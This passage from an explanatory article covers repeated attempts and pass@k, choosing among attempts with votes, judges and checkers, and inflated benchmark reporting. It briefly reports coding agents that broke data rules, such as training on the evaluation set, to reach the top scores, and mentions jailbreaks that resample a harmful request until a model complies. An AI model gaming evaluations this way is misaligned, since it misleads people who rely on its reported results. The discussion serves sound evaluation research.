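Weaker models gained the most in relative terms. As attempts rose from one to 10,000, Gemma-2B's score rose from 0.02% to 7.1% on programming contest problems, and Pythia-160M's rose from 0.27% to 57% on competition mathematics. More attempts don't help, though, when the chance of success is effectively zero. None of the eight Pythia models solved a single programming contest problem, even with 10,000 attempts at each.

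Brown and colleagues also found that five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite for $10.80. One attempt with GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39, and one with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. These are pass@k figures, so getting the saving requires a way to tell which of the five attempts worked, such as the benchmark's own tests.

Across most of their tasks, the rise followed a regular curve. The negative logarithm of pass@k fell roughly as a power of k:

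−log(pass@k) ≈ a · k⁻ᵇ

Here a and b are positive numbers that depend on the model and the benchmark. When few problems remain unsolved, the left side is close to the unsolved share. The equation fits some curves badly, such as the one for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on formal proofs.

In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) pointed out that a power law is odd here. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, which shrinks exponentially, much faster than a power of k. They confirmed this problem by problem and traced the slower overall curve to the hardest problems. Easy problems are solved within a few attempts. As k grows, the problems still unsolved have ever smaller values of p, so each further attempt solves fewer of them.

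They proved that the overall curve follows a power law with exponent b if, and under mild conditions only if, the density of problems near p = 0 behaves like p to the power b − 1. The evenly spread benchmark in the first table is the case b = 1, where the unsolved share is 1/(k + 1). With b = 0.3, halving the unsolved share would take about ten times as many attempts.

This explanation also accounts for an exception in experiments on jailbreaking, where an attacker tries many versions of a harmful request until a model complies. Most models followed a power law, but the success rate against Llama 3 8B rose faster. Every prompt worked on that model within the permitted number of attempts, so no group of very hard cases slowed the rise.

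Schaeffer and colleagues used the result for forecasting. They fitted a distribution to the success rates of individual problems and calculated the pass@k curve from it, instead of extending the curve directly. On simulated data, this reduced the relative error in the exponent by about a factor of ten. The forecast still depends on an assumption about problems that the system never solved in the sample. After 100 attempts, a problem with a success rate of 0.001 per attempt is hard to tell from an impossible one, but the system would almost certainly solve it at least once in 10,000 attempts.

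### Long attempts on MLE-bench

An attempt in these experiments was often a single short answer. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect for much longer attempts. The benchmark consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive models. An agent has up to 24 hours to train a model and submit its predictions, and it wins a medal if its score would have earned one against the human competitors.

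OpenAI's o1-preview, in a harness called AIDE, won a medal in 16.9% of competitions with one attempt and 34.1% with eight. In the same harness, GPT-4o rose from 8.7% with one attempt to 17.0% with six, about the same as o1-preview's single-attempt score. Chan and colleagues based these figures on 16 runs for o1-preview and 36 for GPT-4o. They plotted pass@k only up to half the number of runs, which avoids the noisy estimates that occur when k is close to the number of runs.

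GPT-4o was also given a single attempt lasting 100 hours, and it won medals in 11.8% of competitions. Six separate attempts, totaling up to 144 hours, did considerably better. The comparison is loose because the total times differ, but starting afresh seems to have helped GPT-4o more than continuing. Even a single attempt involved a lot of trial and error, because AIDE kept prompting the model to improve its solution until time ran out or it had produced 500 versions.

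Results on MLE-bench have risen a lot since then, but they're hard to compare. *EurekAgent* (2026) reports medals in 85.71% of competitions, with a single run each. That is six of seven competitions selected from the 22 easiest, so one more failure would have lowered the score by 14 points. When a rival system had reported a range of scores over several runs, *EurekAgent* used the top of the range, which favors the rival. *Praxist* (2026) covers all 75 competitions but leaves the public leaderboard out of its comparison because the leaderboard's entries are averages over several runs made under different conventions.

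### When the score is a number instead of a pass

Many tasks have no pass mark and are instead scored on a scale, such as a program's speed or a predictive model's accuracy. For these tasks, the counterpart of pass@k is the expected maximum, which is the average score of the best of k attempts. Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *The Best of N Worlds*, call it max@k and note that it reduces to pass@k when the only possible scores are 0 and 1.

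If scores follow a bell curve, the best of three attempts is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, the best of five 1.16 and the best of ten 1.54. Each extra attempt adds less than the one before. The gain is proportional to the spread, so an erratic system benefits more from repeated attempts than a consistent one with the same average.

*Show Your Work* (2019) brought this calculation into the reporting of machine-learning results. Researchers often train a model with many different settings and report the best outcome, so a team that can run more trials tends to report a better number. The paper recommends publishing a plot of the expected best result against the budget, such as the number of trials. Readers can then compare two methods at equal budgets, and may find that one is better with 5 trials and the other with 50.

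The original estimate of the curve had the same flaw as the shortcut for pass@k. If three trials scored 70, 72 and 80, the 2019 method estimates the expected best of two as 76.2, because it draws with replacement and so can pick the same trial twice. The three actual pairs have maxima of 72, 80 and 80, which average 77.3. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) showed in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that the original estimator is biased and tends to underestimate, and they derived an unbiased replacement.

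*Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021) compared three estimators and found that the unbiased one had the largest variance. It also picked the wrong one of two models more often than either of the biased estimators, and the paper recommends one of those. Avoiding bias matters more than reducing variance when readers will compare a published figure with figures from other budgets, but a small bias that affects both models matters less than noise when choosing between two models tested with the same number of trials.

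### Fifty-two runs of the same agent

*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) measured how much extra attempts raise the score on one such task. Coding agents had to improve a working program that predicts whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late. The score was the resulting model's AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen late flight above a randomly chosen punctual one. The starting program scored 0.7148. In the main study, three agents worked with two language models each, and each of the six pairings ran 52 times under identical conditions, for 312 runs in total.

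To measure how much making k attempts helps, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka considered every possible draw of k runs from a pairing. From each draw, they discarded runs that broke the task's data rules, kept the run that did best on an evaluation set the agents could use, and scored it on a million flights that no agent had seen.

| Attempts | Median AUC of the model kept | 5th percentile | 95th percentile | Gain in the median (95% interval) |
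|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7412 | 0.7220 | 0.7587 | – |
| 3 | 0.7493 | 0.7355 | 0.7641 | 0.0081 (0.0063 to 0.0098) |
| 5 | 0.7526 | 0.7409 | 0.7645 | 0.0114 (0.0085 to 0.0131) |
| 10 | 0.7548 | 0.7460 | 0.7663 | 0.0136 (0.0113 to 0.0154) |

Going from one attempt to three brought more than half of the gain from going to ten. Bad outcomes improved far more than good ones. Between one attempt and ten, the 5th percentile rose by 0.0240 and the 95th by 0.0076. Attempts were drawn with replacement, as in *Show Your Work*, so the figure for ten attempts is probably slightly too low.

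Switching the same agents to a larger model from the same family raised their average score by 0.0091. Allowing three attempts with the smaller model raised it by nearly as much.

Selection was unusually easy here because a run's score on the evaluation set predicted its score on the unseen flights almost perfectly. Choosing with knowledge of the final scores would have produced the same medians. Unseen data also confirmed the gain, unlike the inflation that comes from reporting the highest of several noisy scores. But the gain depended partly on the year. On flights from 2007, a year later than the data used for tuning and scoring, the delivered models kept only a third of their improvement over the starting program.

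Ten of the 312 runs broke the data rules, for instance by training on the evaluation set, and they included the seven highest scores. Discarding them lowered the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695. Anyone who kept only the highest score would probably have picked a run that cheated.

A few attempts were enough to find a better model but not to identify the better agent. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared averages of three runs, the weaker of two pairings came out ahead in 28% to 44% of draws. They estimated that telling two agents apart would take 39 to 113 runs of each, depending on the model.

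### When more attempts change the ranking

Which of two systems scores higher can depend on k. Suppose system A always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest, while system B has a 30% chance of solving each problem on any attempt. A leads by 60% to 30% with one attempt, but B leads by 66% to 60% with three. *MHPP* (2024) found occasional reversals of this kind among programming models.

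The best sampling temperature for a model can depend on the number of attempts. Chen and colleagues found that a version of Codex did best at pass@1 with a temperature of 0.2 and at pass@100 with 0.8. A higher temperature makes attempts more varied, so a large set of them is more likely to include a correct one. Pass@1 and pass@100 figures for the same model may therefore come from different settings.

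The most studied reversals involve reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts problems that a program can check and training makes successful attempts more likely. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared trained models with the base models they started from on mathematics, code and questions about images. The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128.

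A base model with many attempts may guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning by hand for the hardest solved problems in one set. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. They concluded that the training makes the base model's existing solutions more frequent without adding new ones, and narrows the range of problems that the model can solve.

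Bagirov and colleagues saw a smaller effect on programming contests. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model using the share of tests passed as the reward, its pass@1 rose from 21.1% to 25.7% and its pass@128 fell from 54.1% to 51.6%. When they rewarded only programs that passed every test, both measures fell.

*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Yang, 2026) examines how many published reversals could be noise. Estimates at neighboring values of k reuse the same attempts, so separate error bars at each k can't establish that two curves cross. Yang's test requires the trained model to be clearly ahead at some k and clearly behind at a larger one, with error bands that hold for all k at once. Yang tested nine public models at the usual limits on answer length, including four that Yue and colleagues had used as evidence. Only one of the nine passed, and it failed after a correction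 for testing many models.

The limit on answer length can create or hide a reversal, because the grader counts unfinished answers as wrong and base models tend to ramble. On the same 1,000 problems, one trained model never fell behind its base model with a limit of 8,000 tokens. At that limit, the base model failed to finish 31% of its answers, compared with 12% for the trained model. With a limit of 16,000, the trained model fell behind by an amount that noise could explain, and with 32,000 it fell behind by more than noise could explain.

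Yang then ran four trained models and their bases on 1,060 new competition problems, with 128 attempts each and the longest limit.

| Trained model | Lead over its base at k = 1 (points) | Lead at k = 128 (points) | Clear reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | Yes |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | Yes |
| AceReason-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | No |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | No |

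Some trained models do fall behind their base model as the number of attempts grows, but by much less than they lead at k = 1. The two clear reversals began somewhere between 11 and 63 attempts. In a separate experiment with one base model and 3,000 problems, all four versions trained by reinforcement learning fell behind the base model at about 200 attempts and stayed behind up to 4,096. A version trained on worked solutions stayed ahead throughout.

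The losses came from a small group of problems. ProRL's base model solved each of two problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, the model solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other. Training helped with hard problems on average, but on 2% to 3% of the problems that the base model could sometimes solve, the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer and failed in every attempt that Yang recorded.

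Detecting such small losses takes many problems. Yang calculated that, for one model, about a million answers spread over 4,000 problems would detect the reversal 88% of the time, but the same number spread over 1,000 problems would detect it only 49% of the time, because extra attempts at one problem give no information about how the model would do on other problems.

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) models the trade-off mathematically, treating training as a shift of weight among a fixed set of strategies shared by all problems. If each strategy suits only some problems, any shift that raises pass@1 must lower the chance of success on at least one problem. The ranking reverses at large k if that chance falls on the hardest problems, because pass@k depends on them once every easier problem has been solved.

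Training can also widen a lead. *AuXSpec* (2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning to write formal specifications of what programs should do. The trained model scored higher than its starting model at every k, and at k = 256 it led by 96.3% to 85.7%. Its pass@8 was 88.2%, higher than the starting model's score with 256 attempts. It solved 33 problems that the starting model never did, and failed only one that the starting model had solved.

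## How well can the right attempt be picked out?

Someone who needs one program or one proof gains from extra attempts only if a selector can find a correct one among them.

### Two factors in one score

The score of a selector's first choice is pass@k, also called coverage, multiplied by the conditional selection accuracy. Among the problems with at least one correct attempt, conditional selection accuracy is the share on which the selector picks a correct one. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026), a review of evidence on how to spend computing resources, argues for measuring each factor separately from the final score.

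score of the first choice = pass@k × conditional selection accuracy

In the invented five-problem benchmark above, four problems had at least one correct attempt, so pass@4 was 80%. A correct attempt was selected for three of those four, a conditional selection accuracy of 75%. The score was therefore 60%, and the selection gap was 20 percentage points. *Verification Trap* (2026), a study of code generation, measures the same gap, and protein structure prediction contests make a similar distinction between a team's first model and its best.

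Two systems can score 60% for different reasons. One may have a pass@k of 60% and a perfect selector, while the other has a pass@k of 100% and a selector that succeeds 60% of the time. A better selector would help only the second system.

Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together*, measured both factors for a team of three language models. The team discussed each problem under several strategies, and one member then chose among the resulting answers. On three benchmarks of knowledge and logic, the team produced at least one correct answer for 87.9% of the problems and chose a correct one for 72.8%, a gap of about 15 points. When a correct answer was available, the team chose one about 83% of the time, which is its conditional selection accuracy. The answers came from discussions, so 87.9% is not strictly a pass@k figure for independent attempts.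 Across eight benchmarks, such teams improved most over their strongest member where correct reasoning was easiest to tell from incorrect reasoning.

### Majority vote

Voting selects the most common answer among the attempts, so it needs no judge. With enough attempts, this will be the answer the system is most likely to give, which can be correct even if most attempts are wrong. For example, if a system answers correctly 30% of the time and spreads the rest evenly over ten wrong answers, each wrong answer gets only 7% and the correct one wins. But if 40% of attempts are correct and 45% make the same mistake, adding attempts makes the vote more likely to choose the mistake, even as pass@k approaches 100%.

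A benchmark usually contains problems of both kinds, so its consensus score can rise and then fall. Suppose each problem has two possible answers, and the system is right 90% of the time on half the problems and 45% of the time on the other half.

| Attempts per problem | 1 | 5 | 25 | Very many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the easier half | 90% | 99% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| Score on the harder half | 45% | 41% | 31% | 0% |
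| Whole benchmark | 67.5% | 70% | 65% | 50% |

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, list this pattern among the known limits of voting.

### Scoring each attempt

A scoring model scores each attempt, and the highest-scoring one becomes the first choice. The scoring model can be a reward model, which developers train on graded examples, or a general language model prompted to act as a judge.

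A judge's overall accuracy can overstate how well it picks the best response to a prompt. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested an LLM judge on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, with four responses to each prompt. The judge's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference labels across the whole set, but at only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Much of the overall agreement came from differences between prompts, which don't help in choosing among responses to the same one. The judge also gave both responses the same score in 67% of pairs. As a result, it captured only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have given over random choice.

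Choosing among many candidates is harder than judging one pair. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested judges on the work of research agents and found them less accurate when they had to pick the one sound run from a group with four to seven flawed ones. This may be because each extra candidate gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. If a judge prefers the sound run in 90% of pairs and its errors are independent, it would prefer that run to all of five flawed ones only 59% of the time.

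More attempts can make the choice worse, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong answer that the scoring model overrates. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* notes that beyond a suitable number of attempts, a reward model can start selecting answers that score well but are actually worse.

### Tournaments between attempts

A judge can compare two attempts directly instead of scoring each one on its own. In a separate test with two responses per prompt, Landesberg found that direct comparison captured 61% of the possible improvement, up from 21% with individual scoring.

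Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, tested selection on mathematical proofs. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote eight proofs for each of a set of hard competition problems and then chose among them, while human judges with experience of mathematical olympiads graded the proofs. The model used four selection methods. In two, it assessed each proof alone, either as right or wrong or on a scale from 0 to 7. In the other two, it compared proofs in pairs. A knockout bracket drops the loser of each comparison and needs only seven comparisons for eight proofs. A Swiss tournament compares every proof over several rounds and computes a rating from the results, which requires more comparisons.

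A single proof was correct 26% of the time. Choosing among several proofs by assessing each one individually raised the share to 36%, and ranking them by comparison raised it to 47%. Individual assessment stopped improving after about five proofs, but the comparison tournaments were still improving at eight. The bracket tournament came within 3 percentage points of the Swiss tournament, which uses more compute.

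Later experiments did not settle which approach is better. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) gave the scoring method more computation by averaging 32 judgments per proof, and found no clear winner across two sets of proofs and two models. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), a strong scoring model beat both a knockout and a tournament in which every proof meets every other. The number of comparisons in a full tournament also grows quickly, from 28 for eight proofs to 496 for 32. The quality of the judge probably matters more than whether it scores proofs one at a time or compares them.

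Which attempt is picked as best also depends on the judge's instructions. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) uses a knockout tournament in which several judges vote on every match, each looking at one aspect of the answer. Adding a judge with a particular preference shifted the winners towards shorter solutions in mathematics and more aggressive moves in chess.

### MathArena and the 2025 olympiad

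In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) used the knockout bracket to test six models on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. For each of the six problems, a model wrote 32 proofs and judged the 31 matches between them, and human experts graded the winner. GPT-5 came first with an average of 16 out of 42 points (38%), three points short of a bronze medal. Its 24 graded answers, four per problem, cost about $200 to produce.

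One grader briefly looked at some of the proofs from before selection and estimated that scores would probably have been below 10% without it. If this rough estimate holds for GPT-5, at least 28 of its 38 percentage points came from selection. The grader also noticed that some rejected proofs seemed more coherent than the selected ones but contained more factual errors, so the models were evidently not just choosing the best-written proof.

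MathArena averages four attempts on competitions with numerical answers instead of selecting one. GPT-5's 91% on those competitions is a pass@1 score, while its 38% on the olympiad is a best-of-32 score, so the difference understates how much worse GPT-5 does on proofs.

Each model in the olympiad test had to judge its own work, which may have lowered the scores. When Dekoninck and colleagues tested four models as judges, three were least accurate on their own proofs. OpenAI's o3, for example, correctly judged 77% of its own proofs and 85% to 88% of the proofs by the other three models.

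### Visible tests and AlphaCode's ten submissions

Another way to choose among programs is to run them. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes an early system that relied on this. DeepMind's AlphaCode wrote up to a million programs for each programming contest problem but could submit only ten to the hidden tests. It had to choose them using only information a human contestant would have, such as the example tests in the problem statement. The paper reports results as n@k, the share of problems solved with n submissions chosen from k samples, so ten submissions give 10@k. A best-of-k submission is the case where n = 1, and pass@k is the case where n = k.

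AlphaCode first discarded every program that failed the example tests, which removed about 99% of them but could still leave tens of thousands. On about a tenth of the problems, no program passed. A second model then wrote extra test inputs, and the system grouped programs that gave the same outputs. It submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest. This is a vote on how programs behave. Li and colleagues suggest that it works because correct programs tend to behave alike, while programs can be wrong in many ways.

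| Programs written per problem | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved without grouping | 16.9% | 23.9% | 28.2% | 31.8% |
| Solved with grouping | 21.0% | 26.2% | 31.8% | 34.2% |

Grouping 100,000 programs brought the same score as writing a million without grouping them. Better selection was thus worth a tenfold increase in attempts.

In ten simulated contests on the website Codeforces, AlphaCode ranked on average in the top 54.3% with up to ten submissions per problem, and in the top 48.8% with no limit. Removing the limit raised its average number of submissions per solved problem from 2.4 to 28.8.

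### The ceiling set by an imperfect checker

A checker, such as a set of visible tests or a model asked whether a proof is correct, accepts or rejects each attempt. Suppose a system keeps making attempts and submits the first one the checker accepts. Each attempt is correct with probability p, and the checker accepts correct attempts at rate a and wrong ones at rate f.

An attempt is both correct and accepted with probability pa, and both wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)f. The share of accepted attempts that are correct is therefore

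pa / (pa + (1 − p)f)

This formula does not include the number of attempts. Extra attempts make the checker more likely to accept something, but they don't make the accepted answer more likely to be right. With p = 0.1, a = 0.9 and f = 0.1, the share is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.09), or 50%. The next table shows how the score approaches this ceiling if the system submits nothing when the checker rejects every attempt.

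| Attempts | 1 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@k | 10.0% | 41.0% | 65.1% | 99.5% |
| Chance that the checker accepts any attempt | 18% | 63% | 86% | over 99.9% |
| Score of the first accepted attempt | 9.0% | 31.5% | 43.1% | 50.0% |
| Selection gap (points) | 1.0 | 9.5 | 22.0 | 49.5 |

The formula is easier to use with odds, because acceptance multiplies the odds that an attempt is correct by a/f. In this example a/f is 9, which turns odds of 1 to 9 into even odds. Reducing wrong acceptances helps most here. Raising a from 0.9 to 1 raises the ceiling only from 50% to 53%, while lowering f from 0.1 to 0.01 raises it to 91%. The same checker does much better with a stronger system: 90% of accepted answers are correct if half of all attempts are, but only 8% if one attempt in a hundred is.

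A formal proof checker such as Lean should accept no wrong proofs, so f is zero and the ceiling is 100%. The selection gap then disappears, provided that the formal statement matches the intended problem. In *RMA*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) report that Lean accepted proofs from their mathematics agent for 213 of 300 formally stated research results, compared with 121 for Claude Opus 4.8 used directly. These totals don't depend on human judgment about which proof to trust.

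Two methods can raise the ceiling for an imperfect checker. One is to check each attempt again. If the checker's errors were independent between checks, requiring a second acceptance would multiply the odds of a correct answer by 9 a second time, raising the share of correct answers from 50% to 90%. But running the same tests twice doesn't help, because an incorrect program that passed once will pass again. The other method is to compare the accepted attempts instead of taking the first. AlphaCode did this by grouping the programs that had passed the example tests.

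### Experiments on the ceiling

Stroebl and colleagues measured this limit on two sets of programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used each benchmark's original tests as the checker. They then used the much larger test suites of HumanEval+ and MBPP+ to find out whether the accepted programs were really correct. Each model made at least 200 attempts per task on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+.

Weaker models wrote more programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger suite. One such program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it converted decimals to whole numbers. The original tests contained only whole numbers, so they missed the error. For several models, the share of accepted programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's score with a single attempt, so those models could not have matched GPT-4o with this method even with unlimited attempts. The gap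 would not have shown up if the original tests had been used for grading as well as selection.

Stroebl and colleagues gave a correct program a value of 1, no program a value of 0, and a wrong program a penalty. With a penalty of 4, all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models did best with five attempts or fewer, even though the calculation treated computing as free. With a high enough penalty, the best number of attempts was zero. More attempts can do harm because the models solve easy tasks early, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where an accepted program is more likely to be wrong.

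The share of wrong acceptances rose steeply with the number of attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but slowly for the Code Llama models, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. A minority of tasks with poor tests accounted for much of the result.

Even when imperfect selection limits the gain from extra attempts, a smaller model can still catch up with a larger one. In *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model eight attempts per task and a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family one attempt. They used visible tests to choose among the smaller model's programs and different tests to grade the chosen program.

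| Benchmark | 3B model, 8 attempts | 7B model, 8 attempts | 32B model, 1 attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 74.2% | 77.8% | 77.9% |
| HumanEval+ | 87.5% | 89.4% | 85.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 19.8% | 27.5% | 27.1% |
| BigCodeBench | 58.2% | 62.7% | 56.6% |

The 7-billion-parameter model matched or beat the larger one on all four benchmarks, ran faster, and used less than a quarter of the memory. This is consistent with the earlier result that a weaker model can't catch up, because that result applies only when the stronger model's single-attempt score is above the weaker model's ceiling.

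Galanti and colleagues also tried tests written by the model, since users often have none to supply. These recovered a substantial part of the accuracy but caused new failures. Sometimes the tests did not distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones, and sometimes the rule for combining test results selected the wrong program. Weak tests were the main problem on BigCodeBench, while on LiveCodeBench the model often produced no correct program, even with many attempts.

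### How well do models grade research-level proofs?

On competition problems, the best models grade proofs about as well as people do. In tests by Dekoninck and colleagues, GPT-5 agreed with the human verdict on 89.3% of 292 proofs, or 90.8% with a vote over five assessments. Two human judges agreed with each other on 90.4% of proofs, which implies that each was wrong about 5% of the time if their errors were independent. GPT-4.1 was right on only 61% of proofs, which is worse than the 64% it would have scored by rejecting every proof, since 36% were correct.

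Research-level proofs are harder to grade, and there is much less evidence about them. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, used the referee reports from First Proof's June round as an answer key. They kept 16 proofs on which the referees agreed, 13 flawed and 3 correct, with 24 separate errors in total. GPT-5.5 found 54% of the errors when it read each proof as a whole, and 66% when it first rewrote the proof as a series of small claims, each with its own assumptions, and checked them one at a time. In both cases, about a quarter of its objections matched no error the referees had reported.

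These figures may understate how well such a checker would select proofs, since one serious error is enough to reject a proof. The set has too few correct proofs to show how often the checker would reject a correct one.

Repeating the check helped less than the formula for independent errors suggests. Extra runs raised the share of errors found from 66% to 71% with the claim-by-claim method but barely changed it when the model read proofs whole, presumably because it kept missing the same errors. On 100 research papers whose authors had later corrected a mistake, eight runs of the smaller GPT-5.4 mini still missed about 40% of the known errors with either method.

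*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* covered 21 proofs, including the two Aletheia proofs of problem 7. A model that read each proof as a whole caught 8 of the 10 invalid ones. The two it missed made false claims about specialist topics look rigorous. A stricter method, which required the model to justify every step, caught all 10 but failed to verify 3 of the 11 valid proofs because it did not accept assumptions that specialists leave unstated.

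Ten invalid proofs are too few to give a precise error rate, but the first result illustrates why that rate matters. If a checker accepted every correct proof and two in ten wrong ones, and a system proved one problem in ten per attempt, only 36% of the accepted proofs would be correct.

### Whose ability does the score measure?

A selector adds its own knowledge to the result. When human experts choose, as they did for Aletheia's preferred solutions in February, someone without their expertise can't expect the same result, and nobody can repeat the choice exactly.

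An automatic selector is different because it comes with the product. AlphaCode, for example, filters and groups the programs it generates without any extra effort from the user. Many commercial models probably include something similar. Scientific American describes ChatGPT 5.5 Pro as several models in one opaque framework, and reports that companies and academics use additional models to check a basic model's work. Excluding automatic selectors would therefore mainly penalize developers who disclose them.

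The selector must use only information that a user would also have. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* calls a benchmark's answer key privileged information if the system would not have it in actual use. Visible tests can raise the same problem. Galanti and colleagues had to set aside some of BigCodeBench's own tests for selection, and a programmer who has written no tests would not benefit from this kind of selection.

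The resulting score still measures the whole system and is a poor measure of the model that wrote the attempts, because a strong judge can make a weak writer look good. The judge's skill may also come from other models. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), for instance, trains a 4-billion-parameter checker for coding agents on data that starts from 500 successful runs by Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Publishing pass@1 next to the score of the judge's first choice would let readers see how much the judge contributed. In the experiment with o4-mini, judging contributed 21 of the 47 points. The same model wrote and judged the proofs, so both parts of the score measured its ability.

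### Submitting nothing

Abstention adds a threshold to selection. The selector scores the attempts and picks the highest-scoring one, but submits it only if its score is high enough. This works even with a single attempt.

The right threshold for submitting an answer depends on the penalty for a mistake. In the simplified version of First Proof's October rule, the threshold was a 50% chance of being correct. If a wrong answer loses c times as many points as a correct one earns, and a blank scores 0, the threshold is c/(1 + c). With c = 4, it is 80%. The checker in the example above can raise an answer's chance of being correct to at most 50%, so with that penalty the system should leave every problem blank. Stroebl and colleagues also found cases in practice where the best number of attempts was zero.

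Models rarely abstain unless someone builds in a threshold, such as Aletheia's filter in the February round. Of the more than 1,700 incorrect solutions that Dekoninck and colleagues analyzed, only 114 included a statement that the model could not solve the problem, and all but five of those came from o3.

Zhao and colleagues' agent has a more explicit rule. It declares a problem solved only if a judging model considers the proof complete and no open gap threatens the main conclusion. Otherwise, it keeps working until it stalls or runs out of rounds, and it can record the strongest partial result with the missing step marked as open. Outside the official rounds, human experts judged 8 of its 10 answers to the February problems correct and passed 8 of 10 on the June problems.

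Barkallah and colleagues set a stricter threshold by accepting a proof only if it passes all of several independent checks. Adding checks rejects more wrong proofs, but also more correct ones.

A threshold can also determine whether to make more attempts. In *SWE-VERIFIER*, the checker scores the agent's first proposed action. If the score is high, the agent carries out the action. If it is low, the agent generates alternatives, and the same checker picks the one with the highest score. The number of attempts therefore varies from step to step, with the extra computation going to steps where the first action scored low.

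## What happens when only the best runs or model versions are reported?

When a developer publishes only the best of several benchmark runs, settings or model versions, it chooses after seeing the scores. So the published score is partly luck, which won't carry over to the next test.

### The winner's curse in numbers

Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions and a system has a 50% chance of answering each one correctly. Its true score is 50%. The number of correct answers in one run has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5, so roughly seven runs in ten score between 45% and 55%. If the developer makes ten runs and reports only the best, the reported score averages about 57.7%, because the highest of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean.

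| Runs made | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average overstatement by the best run, 100 questions (points) | 0 | 2.8 | 5.8 | 7.7 | 9.3 | 11.2 |
| The same with 1,000 questions (points) | 0 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.6 |

These figures assume that the runs are independent, that they all have the same true score, and that the model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly. The last assumption gives the most noise possible, and real benchmarks are less noisy. Bjarnason and colleagues measured run-to-run standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.8 points on SWE-bench Verified. With that much variation, the best of ten runs would overstate the true score by about 1.1 to 2.8 points.

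When the runs come from different versions of a model, the top score also reflects real differences in quality. In the next table, the noise stays at 5 points, but the true scores of the ten versions also follow a bell curve.

| Standard deviation of the true scores | Top observed score, above the average version | True score of that version, above the average | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 7.7 | 0 | 7.7 |
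| 3 points | 9.0 | 2.4 | 6.6 |
| 6 points | 12.0 | 7.1 | 4.9 |
| 10 points | 17.2 | 13.8 | 3.4 |

Testing many versions is therefore a sensible way to find a better one, especially if they differ a lot. But in every row, the winning score still overstates the winner's quality. To get an unbiased figure, the developer can test the chosen version once more and publish that result, whatever it is. This test should use new questions, since the version may have won partly because the old ones happened to suit it.

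### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, a visitor enters a prompt, reads responses from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site turns these votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that accounts for each opponent's strength. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their matchups, excluding ties.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined about 2 million battles and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. Several of them work at Cohere, a company that competes on the Arena, and they began the study after noticing that Cohere's model seemed to appear in fewer battles than its rivals. When they asked the organisers, they learned that some companies were testing several versions of a model in private. A company could see the scores and release the version it preferred without publishing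 the other scores.

To find out how common this was, Singh and colleagues collected about 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and traced the anonymous models to their makers. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta, which tested them in March, shortly before it released Llama 4. Meta had another 16 on the Arena's separate leaderboard for images, for a total of 43. Google had 10 private variants and Reka had one. The researchers found none from academic laboratories.

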